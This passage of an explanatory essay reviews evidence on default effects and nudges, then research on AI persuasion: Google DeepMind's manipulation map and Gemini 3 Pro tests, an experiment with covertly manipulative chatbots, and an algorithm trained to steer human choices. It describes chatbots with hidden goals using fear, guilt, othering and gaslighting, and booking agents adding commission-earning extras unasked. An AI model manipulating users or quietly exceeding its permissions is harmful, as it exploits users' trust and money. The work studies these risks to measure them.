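The comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because "consent" means different things in the two groups. A German consented by signing up, while an Austrian consented by not objecting, even if they had never heard of the register. Two countries with identical opinions about donation but different defaults would still have very different consent rates if most of their citizens had never thought about it.

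Actual donation rates differ much less. Johnson and Goldstein used data from 1991 to 2001 and adjusted for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion. They estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, about 16 percent more. Gimbel and colleagues, who used 1999 data and included more of Eastern Europe, had estimated a difference of 56.5 percent.

The gap is smaller partly because families can object regardless of what is on the register. Registration still seems to matter. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable patients 32 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered, though people who register may also have more willing families. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum reviewed the wider evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020) and found higher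 rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out, but described the default as one factor among many.

The consent rate is the right measure of success for a persuader that needs only a recorded yes, such as permission to share data. It will greatly exaggerate success if the persuader needs people to do something later.

Countries differ in many ways besides their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were not organ donors by default, another that they were, and a third had to choose without a default. Switching from the default took one click. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,446 Americans (*Defaults versus framing*, 2023).

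| Default | Consent, original | Consent, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Not a donor | 42% | 62.5% |
| Donor | 82% | 73.5% |
| None | 79% | 69.7% |

The effect replicated, but the gap between the two defaults fell from 40 points to 11. Compared with having no default, making people donors by default raised consent by only 3 or 4 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of these sizes. Making them non-donors by default lowered consent by 37 points in the original and by 7 in the replication. Most people were willing to donate, so the default had a larger effect here when it went against what the majority would have chosen.

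### Effort, recommendation or ownership

Johnson and Goldstein proposed three reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, because they have to make up their minds and fill in a form. They may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. They may also treat the default as something they already have, so loss aversion makes them reluctant to give it up.

Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one at a time. In the online experiment, switching took only a click, yet the default still mattered, so paperwork can't be the whole explanation. Participants still had to make the mental effort of choosing. When Virginia required residents to make a choice about donation, over 24 percent declined to state a preference.

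Experimenters can test whether people read a default as a recommendation by changing who set it. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found in 2017 that defaults worked less well when people distrusted the person who had designed the choice. To test whether a sense of ownership contributes to the effect, experimenters can call an option the status quo without preselecting it. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel did this with arbitrary policy options in 2010 and found that the label made an option more attractive. A label takes no effort to undo, but some people might still take it as a hint about which policy is better.

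Whether the default effect is a bias depends on its cause. Accepting a preselected option because an expert probably chose it is a sensible inference, like learning something from a speaker's choice of frame. Saving effort is also sensible when little is at stake. Johnson and Goldstein doubt that saving effort justifies accepting the default for retirement savings, where a few minutes' work can be worth a great deal of money.

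### The average and the spread

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people and found that defaults had an average effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the share of people choosing an option was about 27 percentage points higher when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. That is larger than the 22-point gap in close copies of the disease problem.

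The 27 points are the difference between two opposite defaults, because the meta-analysis left out comparisons with a neutral question. A persuader sets only one default, so if the user would otherwise have faced a blank form, the gain could be much smaller, as it was with the donor default.

The results also varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 found significantly positive effects, 10 found no significant effect and 2 found significantly negative effects. Nearly all of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults affected consumer purchases more, by about 0.73 standard deviations after adjustment for other features of the studies, and appeared to affect environmental choices less. The researchers speculate that people may hold their preferences about products less strongly. If the pattern is real, sellers have more to gain from defaults than climate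 campaigns do.

To learn why some defaults have larger effects than others, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design suggested a recommendation, made switching difficult or made people feel they already had the default option. Defaults that suggested a recommendation or a sense of ownership had larger effects. Difficulty made no detectable difference, but few of the studies made switching very difficult. Chile, by contrast, once replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarized statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), which covers many ways of making choices easier or harder, found its largest average effect (*d* = 0.52) for changes in effort, so hiding a cancel button probably does stop some customers from cancelling.

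*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. This result is hard to reconcile with the account of the research in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, which holds that susceptibility to nudges does not depend on whether people decide automatically or deliberately. According to the same account, telling people about a nudge does not weaken it, but its effect does depend on whether they already wanted the option.

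The wording of a question can also matter more than its default. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a 2002 experiment that asked people whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. About 61 percent agreed to hear about them under either default, but the share was 92 percent when the statement read "Notify me about more health surveys" and only 29 percent when it read "Do NOT notify me." Some people may have misread the negative version. The original study found a default effect but had only about 39 people in each condition.

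### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open and barely alters the incentives. In January 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects from 212 publications, with an average *d* of 0.43. They found signs of publication bias but judged it moderate.

Six months later, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data. They combined several statistical models of publication bias and gave more weight to those that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04. Because many studies reported more than one result, they also repeated the analysis using only the most precise estimate from each study.

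| Type of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected *d* | Corrected *d*, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (such as making facts simpler or more visible) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure (such as defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

For information and assistance, the corrected data favored no average effect. For structure, the first correction was inconclusive, with a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.43, and the second favored an effect by about three to one. The structure category includes changes to effort and to the range of options as well as defaults, so its average does not estimate the effect of defaults alone.

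Other statisticians got a similar overall figure in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022). Their corrected average was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The argument has since moved to narrower topics. In May 2026, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues published a report whose title begins *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

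Data Colada objected that an average across such different interventions means little. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was important, and they had already written in their original letter that some nudges might work.

Replication Index also questions the correction itself. The models assume that the true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91 percent of the published estimates are positive. The models therefore imply that researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

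Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects in Maier and colleagues' model average 0.26. That is weaker support for nudging than it sounds, since the positive half of any bell curve centered on zero has an average above zero. But a company that can test hundreds of designs on its users may keep only the ones that work, so the spread of effects could matter more to it than the average effect.

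The third contribution to the dispute, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), avoided publication bias by using the records of two nudge units, teams that run behavioral experiments for American federal and local governments. The records covered every trial, whatever the result. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in 26 trials from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 government trials with 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

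The 1.4-point figure doesn't cover defaults, though critics of nudging sometimes cite it against them. DellaVigna and Linos left out the only government trial that changed a default, and they note that the units' circumstances largely prevented such changes. Most of the nudges were letters and emails that simplified a message, reminded people of a deadline or told them what others did. The figure is a better guide to what a chatbot might gain from small changes in wording, though a chatbot, unlike a letter, can answer questions.

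### What survives for defaults

Default effects have their own evidence. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these did. Those tests were also older and simpler than the methods Maier and colleagues used. The organ donation replication is more convincing because the researchers registered their plans in advance. It confirmed the effect, but at about a quarter of its original size.

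Evidence for default effects also comes from decisions about real money. Johnson and Goldstein give the example of New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which both offered drivers a cheaper insurance policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with a full right. The limited policy was the default in New Jersey, where 79 percent of drivers kept it, and the full policy was the default in Pennsylvania, where 70 percent kept it. In an experiment that randomly assigned the default, 53 percent of participants chose the full right to sue when it was the default and 23 percent when it was not.

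The most influential case came from retirement saving. One American firm had enrolled new employees in its savings plan only if they asked. When it began putting 3 percent of their pay into the plan unless they objected, the share who saved anything rose from 31 to 86 percent. But the new default also led fewer people to save more than 3 percent.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, asked how much of such gains lasts. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. Because the policies applied only to new employees, the researchers could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

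Early studies encouraged extrapolating from the first year of employment, which suggests that automatic savings policies raised saving by 2.6 percent of income. Including later behavior lowers the estimate to 0.6 percent. Many employees outside the automatic plans started saving on their own and caught up. In a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first automatic increase, compared with about 85 percent suggested by an earlier study. Some employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs cashed out 42 percent of their balances.

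Nine firms is a small sample. The investment company Vanguard reports that about 60 percent of employees in its plans accept the increases. The estimates are higher with Vanguard's rates, but still well below 2.6.

Defaults therefore seem to have their largest effect at the start and to weaken each time people revisit the decision. This matters to an employer who wants workers to retire with more money, but it may not matter to a seller who earns a commission on the day of the sale.

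### Who can set one

A chatbot that only talks doesn't control the form. It can call one plan the standard choice, or say it will assume the user wants that plan, but the user still has to go elsewhere to buy it. Of the three causes of default effects, the chatbot can mainly use the implied recommendation, so the relevant evidence is research on advice, such as the South Korean pension experiment. If the AI system in that experiment had set a default instead of giving advice, its portfolio would have taken effect unless people changed it.

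An AI agent that books travel, completes forms or shops for a user is in a stronger position. If someone asks it for a flight to Lisbon on Friday, the agent has to choose the airline, fare and baggage, and decide whether to tick the box for travel insurance. The user then sees a completed booking and a button to approve it, so the agent has set the default for every detail they didn't mention.

Any of the three causes could make the user accept the insurance. Removing it means redoing part of a job they wanted to avoid. They may assume that an assistant that knows their plans had a reason to include it, and the trip on the screen may already feel like theirs. People who delegate a task are also often short of time, and White and colleagues found that defaults had the most influence under that condition.

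On the other hand, a user who notices a charge they didn't ask for may stop trusting the agent, and distrust weakens defaults. People or institutions set the defaults in the experiments above, so researchers have to measure the size of the effect for agents separately, by comparing a default with a neutral question. They could have some users approve a booking that already includes insurance, ask others whether they want it, and count how many in each group pay for it.

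Sometimes an agent completes the purchase without asking for approval. The user then makes no decision, so there is no default effect, and a bias catalog doesn't cover this case. With AI agents, the danger depends at least as much on their permissions as on any bias in the user. A developer who reads only the chat transcript could miss an agent adding an extra to every order. The test suggested for slanted advice would work better here, changing only which extras earn the operator a commission and counting what the agent puts in the basket.

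Removing all defaults isn't practical. People delegate a booking partly to avoid answering thirty questions about it, and some will refuse to choose even when asked, as some did in Virginia. A narrower rule would have the agent leave out any paid extra the user hasn't requested. That is still a default, and it will sometimes leave a traveler without insurance they would have wanted, but the operator could no longer make money from boxes the user failed to notice.

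## Chatbots given a list of manipulation tactics

Developers can search a chatbot's replies for the manipulation tactics on a list, or they can give the chatbot the list, tell it to influence people and measure how well it does. Two research teams have compared chatbots that had such a list with chatbots that had only a hidden goal. One team took its tactics from the Google DeepMind map mentioned in the first section. That map also includes several entries from the bias catalogs.

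### The 2024 map

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information," in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. The paper's example of a heuristic is the tendency to see losses as more significant than equal gains, for which it cites Tversky and Kahneman (1992).

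Under this definition, what counts as manipulation depends partly on what counts as a bias. For example, the chatbot in the section on framing described its operator's treatment truthfully, but only by its survival rate. If the patient's response to that wording was a bias, the chatbot manipulated her by exploiting it. If her response was a reasonable inference, the chatbot manipulated her only if a slanted choice of true statements counts as misrepresenting information.

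The map lists 37 features of AI systems in six groups: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalization, deception, manipulative strategies, and "alteration of choice environment." The last group is the closest to a bias catalog. Its five entries are anchoring, the default rule, the decoy effect, reference-point framing and cherry-picking. The main text and the appendix cite the same works for each entry.

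El-Sayed and colleagues illustrate anchoring with a chatbot that chooses which topics to raise when a user asks for the "most important" political questions, and they cite a 2011 literature review by Furnham and Boo. Anchoring is well supported, but by experiments that use a number and a comparison question. The chatbot example has neither, so those experiments don't test it. The chatbot may well influence what the user thinks about, but that would need separate evidence.

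The default rule has a similar problem. The map cites a 2017 work by Sunstein and gives the example of a company that shows users sample prompts. These samples aren't defaults, because a user who ignores them doesn't send one.

For the decoy effect, the map cites a 1995 study of travel and tourism by Josiam and Hobson. Its example, taken from the popular catalog The Decision Lab, is that a recommendation very different from what a user likes may change how the user sees the other recommendations. That may be true, but such a recommendation is not necessarily a decoy, because a decoy has to resemble the option it helps.

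The map's source for reference-point framing is the 1979 article that introduced prospect theory. El-Sayed and colleagues add that AI models can use such framing to manipulate users, but they cite no experiment in which a model did so.

Cherry-picking is not a cognitive bias, because a person who hears only the good points of a product can reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The map refers to a 2022 paper on an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy and a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Neither measured how much selective information changes people's decisions.

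None of the five entries gives an effect size or mentions a failed replication, but the map was not meant to review the evidence for each effect. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted to identify features that developers could work on, and kept those with clear links to persuasion in the existing literature. They write that the set "is not comprehensive and serves as a starting point only," because there were too many possible mechanisms and too little research on them.

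They also ranked the six groups by risk of process harm. This is the harm that manipulation does to a person's autonomy whether or not it succeeds, so the ranking doesn't measure how persuasive the tactics are. Deception and manipulative strategies ranked highest, and alteration of the choice environment ranked in the middle.

### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Two years later, a team that included several people who had worked on the map tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in total. There was one study for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

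Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented supplements.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the explicit condition, participants talked to a chatbot that the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and told to use specific manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit condition, the researchers gave the chatbot the hidden goal but didn't tell it to use the tactics, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Conversations in both conditions lasted at least five exchanges. In the control condition, participants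 turned over cards with short written arguments.

Afterward, participants stated their views again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give some of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and invest an extra bonus. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and products didn't exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

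Recording these decisions is an improvement on measuring only opinions, but it is less clear how well they measure whether participants obeyed the chatbot. In the finance studies, for example, participants invested their bonus in whatever mix of funds they had settled on. Someone who had rejected the chatbot's advice could still invest, so this outcome partly measures participants' confidence in their final plan.

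### The eight tactics the researchers counted

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight "manipulative cues," which they describe as drawn from the 2024 map:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning (blaming or disparaging another group)
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
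- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Six of the eight correspond to entries in the map's group of manipulative strategies. For example, doubt in your own perception corresponds to the map's gaslighting entry. The map has no entry named after false urgency or doubt in the people around you. None of the eight comes from the choice-environment group, so the researchers did not count anchors, defaults, decoys, reference-point frames or cherry-picking.

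They chose the eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who considered them the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. That is a sensible reason to count them, but as a result, the largest human test based on the map provides no evidence about the map's entries on cognitive biases.

Every condition in the experiment used cherry-picked information. The cards in the control condition were deliberately one-sided. If the researchers wanted to steer a participant toward the risky fund, the cards gave three arguments for it and three against the safe one. The chatbots also argued for one side. Comparing the conditions therefore can't show how much cherry-picking influenced people.

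The researchers used another language model as a judge to count the cues. In the policy studies, it found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering, and appeals to guilt. The researchers did not count cues in the finance and health studies because they had checked the judge's accuracy only on policy conversations.

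The judge classified 95 percent of clear examples correctly. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time. Experts agreed with the judge more than with those raters, but their agreement with the judge was only slightly above chance. The large gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain because people don't agree on what counts as, say, an exaggerated appeal to fear.

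Because 8.8 percent of replies in the non-explicit condition contained a cue, many people in that condition encountered one, and the experiment compares more cues with fewer rather than with none. If each reply had an independent 8.8 percent chance of containing a cue, about 37 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with about 84 percent at the explicit rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because the cues probably cluster in some conversations.

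The researchers also simulated conversations in which language models played the participants, and added a chatbot whose only instruction was to help the user decide. That chatbot used a cue in 1.9 percent of its replies, compared with 22.3 percent for the one with a hidden goal and 64.5 percent for the one told to manipulate. Simulated users are a poor substitute for people, but the comparison suggests that a hidden goal is enough to make the model use many of these tactics without a list.

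### More cues, but similar results

The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. A view "flipped" if it started on the side the researchers were arguing against and ended on the other side. It "strengthened" if it started neutral or on the favored side and moved at least halfway from there to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
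|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
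| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, both chatbots changed more views and won more signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. One chatbot was given the tactics and used cues more than three times as often as the other, but the two did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes.

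The chatbots had their largest effects on views in finance, where the share of participants whose view strengthened was 7 percentage points higher with the manipulation tactics than without them. For the other three outcomes, the chatbots with and without the tactics had about the same effect.

In the health results, by contrast, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did, and the chatbot given the tactics flipped more views than either. The tactics seem to have added 9 points to the share of views that strengthened and 14 points to the share that flipped. The tactics had no detectable effect on whether people paid for the supplement or asked to see an adviser.

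Fear and guilt may work especially well on people worried about their health, but the participants' ratings suggest another possible explanation. On a five-point scale, they rated the health chatbot with only a hidden goal an average of 2.78 for being knowledgeable and 2.71 for being helpful, and the one told to manipulate 3.32 and 3.16. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made it less engaging. The longer instructions may have made up for this by giving the chatbot more to say. Without cue counts for health, no one can tell which explanation is right.

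The cards in the health studies, which took the form of reviews from a focus group, changed views more often than the cards in the other studies. This makes the chatbots look weaker by comparison in the health studies, but it doesn't affect the difference between the two chatbots, since neither used the cards.

The differences between the chatbots and the cards also don't show what the hidden goal contributed, because none of the human studies included a chatbot without one. A chatbot can answer questions and hold people's attention in ways that cards can't, which the researchers suggest as a reason for the large effects in finance.

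Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay for something, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A company that measured only opinions, or tested only Americans, could therefore misjudge how much its chatbot influences what people do in other countries.

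### Which cues went with changed views

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether participants who encountered a particular cue were more likely to change their views or act. Appeals to fear and appeals to guilt, two of the three most common cues, were associated with less change. Othering and making people doubt those around them were associated with more change in beliefs.

These are correlations from an exploratory analysis. The researchers left out rare cues and did not adjust for testing many correlations at once. Even if no cue had any effect, one in every 20 tests would be significant on average. The researchers also corrected the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

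A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that the chatbot chose when to use each cue. It could respond to what people wrote, so it may have used fear mostly on those who were resisting its other arguments. The resulting correlation between fear and agreement could be very misleading. Suppose 200 people talk to a chatbot, and fear has no effect on any of them. Half are open-minded, and 60 percent of these agree with the chatbot. The other half are stubborn, and 20 percent of these agree. If the chatbot appeals to fear with 20 of the open-minded people and 80 of the stubborn ones, 28 percent of the people it tries to frighten will agree, compared with 52 percent of the rest.

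Of the 100 people who encounter fear, 28 percent agree (12 open-minded people and 16 stubborn ones). Of the 100 who don't, 52 percent agree (48 open-minded and 4 stubborn). Fear appears to lower agreement by 24 percentage points, although it has no effect. Even if fear raised everyone's chance of agreeing by 5 points, only 33 percent of those who encountered it would agree, so it would still appear to lower agreement.

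The positive correlations could mislead for similar reasons. The chatbot might disparage the other side mostly after a user has started to agree. Some policies that prompt attacks on a group may also be ones people change their minds about easily. Longer conversations give the chatbot more chances to use any cue, and people who keep talking may differ from those who stop at the minimum.

A developer therefore can't conclude that appeals to fear are harmless or that othering is the tactic to worry about. To measure the effect of fear, an experimenter would have to randomly assign which users encounter it. The comparison between the explicit and non-explicit conditions is more trustworthy because the researchers assigned those at random, but it measures only the combined effect of a set of instructions.

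### A smaller experiment with a neutral chatbot

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions with one of three chatbots. The neutral chatbot was meant to benefit the user, a condition the Gemini studies lacked. The second had a hidden goal and instructions to influence the user covertly. The third had the same goal and instructions, plus a set of established tactics from the psychological literature.

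Each participant faced three imaginary situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included products that were excessive or didn't exist, and the harmful emotional ones included blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation, and the researchers counted how often they moved to a harmful option or to the good one.

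| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The table uses figures from the results section, which match the effect sizes reported there. The abstract gives somewhat different rates of harmful financial choices for the neutral chatbot (35.8 percent) and the one with only a hidden goal (62.3 percent).

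The hidden goal raised the rate of harmful choices by about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. All three groups talked to a chatbot, so the novelty of a conversation can't explain the increase. Adding the list of manipulation tactics barely changed how often people moved to a harmful option.

The ratings were less consistent. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the chatbot with tactics raised people's ratings of the option it was promoting by *d* = 0.68 in financial decisions, while the one without tactics raised them by *d* = 0.48. In emotional decisions, the order was reversed (0.34 and 0.56). Sabour and colleagues suggest that the tactics may help when people defer to an AI system's apparent expertise. That could be right, but the reversal could also be due to chance, since both experiments were small.

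The chatbot with the list mainly used pleasant tactics. Pleasure induction appeared in 30 percent of its financial replies and 46 percent of its emotional ones, while guilt trips appeared in only 2 and 5 percent. Its financial replies also often used diversion (23 percent) and justification (16 percent). Diversion may resemble the map's cherry-picking, since both draw attention away from important facts. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, relied mostly on fear, blame and guilt, so a list that fits one chatbot's tactics may leave out another's.

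Tactics may also make people suspicious. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive, but in the financial group, 29 percent of those who talked to the chatbot with tactics brought it up, compared with 13 percent for the chatbot with only a hidden goal and none for the neutral one. The percentages correspond to 11 and 5 people out of 38, too few to be sure that the two manipulative chatbots differed. But if suspicion makes some people resist, it could cancel out a tactic's effect on others.

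### What the list added

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the list of tactics had no detectable effect on how often people moved to a harmful option, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect large enough to be useful to a seller. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 37 to 41 people who each made three decisions. If those decisions are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 14 percentage points fewer harmful choices with the tactics to 11 or 12 points more. The true intervals are probably wider, because one person's three decisions are likely to resemble each other.

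The Gemini studies were larger and give a more precise estimate. In the policy studies, the tactics raised the share of flipped views by about 3 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −3 to 9. The chatbot with the tactics also did at least slightly better on all 12 outcomes across the three topics, but only three differences were statistically significant, and all three concerned views. The list probably helped a little in some settings, but any effect on what people did was too small to detect.

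The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because the chatbot without it was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. If the chatbot with the list had no such instructions, some of its small advantage could come from being freer to lie.

The list could have a small benefit even if the tactics work, because a model with a hidden goal may already use the effective ones. Language models are trained on text that includes advertising and advice on how to persuade, and Gemini 3 Pro used some of the eight cues without being told to. The tactics could also be useless, and the chatbots could be persuading people by other means, such as making many factual claims. The list would add little in either case, and neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

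Counting cues can still be worthwhile, because if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, there is reason to want a chatbot that uses less of it. But the count is a poor measure of influence. The results suggest that if a developer trained the policy chatbot to cut its cue rate from 30 to 9 percent, it would change nearly as many minds as before.

The experiments don't show how useful the bias entries were. Akbulut and colleagues did not count them or vary them separately, and the most common tactics in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were not anchors, defaults or reference-point frames. A chatbot in either experiment might have used an anchor on its own, but neither experiment measured whether that changed a decision.

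A better test would give every chatbot the same hidden goal and the same rules about honesty, then randomly assign each conversation a single tactic, no tactic, or irrelevant instructions of the same length. The irrelevant instructions would show whether longer prompts alone make a chatbot more engaging, as may have happened in the health studies. In the anchoring conversations, the finance chatbot could first ask whether the risky fund will grow by more or less than some high figure, then make its case. The test would need about 4,400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference when about half of the participants change their minds. The comparison of flipped views on policy had just over 500.

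## An algorithm that learned to steer choices without being told any bias

The chatbots in the previous section had probably learned a lot about persuasion from their training text, whether or not they also had a list of tactics. An algorithm that learns only from records of people's choices is a clearer test of whether a machine needs a bias catalog. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes such an algorithm. It was given recorded choices, a goal and a budget, but no information about psychology, and it influenced people in three different tasks.

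### A model of the player, and an opponent for the model

Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a learner model, a neural network that predicts a person's next choice. The network keeps an internal state, a short row of numbers that it updates after each trial with the person's action and its outcome. From that state, it calculates a probability for each possible next action. The penalty during training is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the action the person took. If *p* was 0.8, the penalty is 0.22, and if it was 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The networks were small, with 3 to 10 units depending on the task.

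The standard models of learning, which they could have used instead, assume that people learn in a particular way. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had warned in *Models that learn how humans learn* that such models may miss part of what people do.

Next, the researchers froze the learner model and trained an adversary against it. The adversary was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions score well. It scored when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. In two of the three tasks, it could read the learner model's internal state before deciding what the player would get. A reward given early can change choices much later, so the adversary had to learn a strategy for the whole game. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with human volunteers.

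Finally, the adversary played against new people. The learner model now updated its state from each person's real choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used that state to decide what to do next.

### Two squares with 25 rewards each

In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square carried a reward, and people received whatever was on the square they picked. The adversary's goal was to get people to pick one of the squares, called the target, but it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each. If it had assigned too few, the program put the missing rewards on the last trials.

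Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70 percent of the time. The two squares held equal numbers of rewards, so about 50 percent would have meant no influence.

The adversary could do this because people saw only what their own choice had earned. If they picked the target while the other square held a reward, they never found out about that reward. The invented sequence below, with eight trials and three rewards per square, shows how an adversary can use this.

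| Trial | Reward on target | Reward on other square | Person picks | Person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Target | Win |
| 2 | Yes | No | Target | Win |
| 3 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 4 | No | No | Other | Nothing |
| 5 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 6 | Yes | No | Target | Win |
| 7 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 8 | No | No | Other | Nothing |

The person happens to start with the target and wins twice. The learner model now predicts that they will almost certainly pick it again, so on trial 3 the adversary puts a reward on the other square, where they don't find it. Winning nothing makes them more likely to switch, so the adversary leaves the other square empty on trial 4. People who have just tried the other square and won nothing tend to go straight back to the target, which lets the adversary safely put a second reward on the other square on trial 5. A win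 on trial 6 keeps them interested in the target. The adversary puts the last of the other square's rewards there on trial 7 and leaves it empty on trial 8, when the person tries it again.

By the end, the person has won three of six tries with the target and neither of two with the other square. Each square held three rewards over the eight trials.

In simulated games, the adversary used these moves and a few others. It began by rewarding the target choice several times in a row, then did so less often, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed the player's choices. When a player moved away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded it more often.

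The person's reasoning is hard to fault. They remembered their results correctly and preferred the square that had rewarded them more often. They wrongly assumed that the rewards didn't depend on what they were about to do, but that assumption holds for most things people learn about by trial and error. They resemble the patient who hears only survival rates from a chatbot, because both draw a sensible conclusion from selected evidence.

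A test with simulated players supports this reading. Dezfouli and colleagues generated data from 1,000 players that followed Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. A Q-learner keeps an estimate *Q* of what each option is worth. After choosing an option and receiving a reward *r* (1 or 0), it changes that option's estimate to

*Q* + α × (*r* − *Q*),

where α determines how far one result moves the estimate. It then tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. An adversary trained on these players' choices got Q-learners to pick the target 73.4 percent of the time, slightly more than the other adversary managed with people. A learner evidently doesn't need any peculiarly human bias to be open to this kind of influence.

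After each choice, the screen could show what both squares had held, which would be a different remedy from a warning about biases. The person in the table would then see the three wasted rewards and learn that the squares were equally good.

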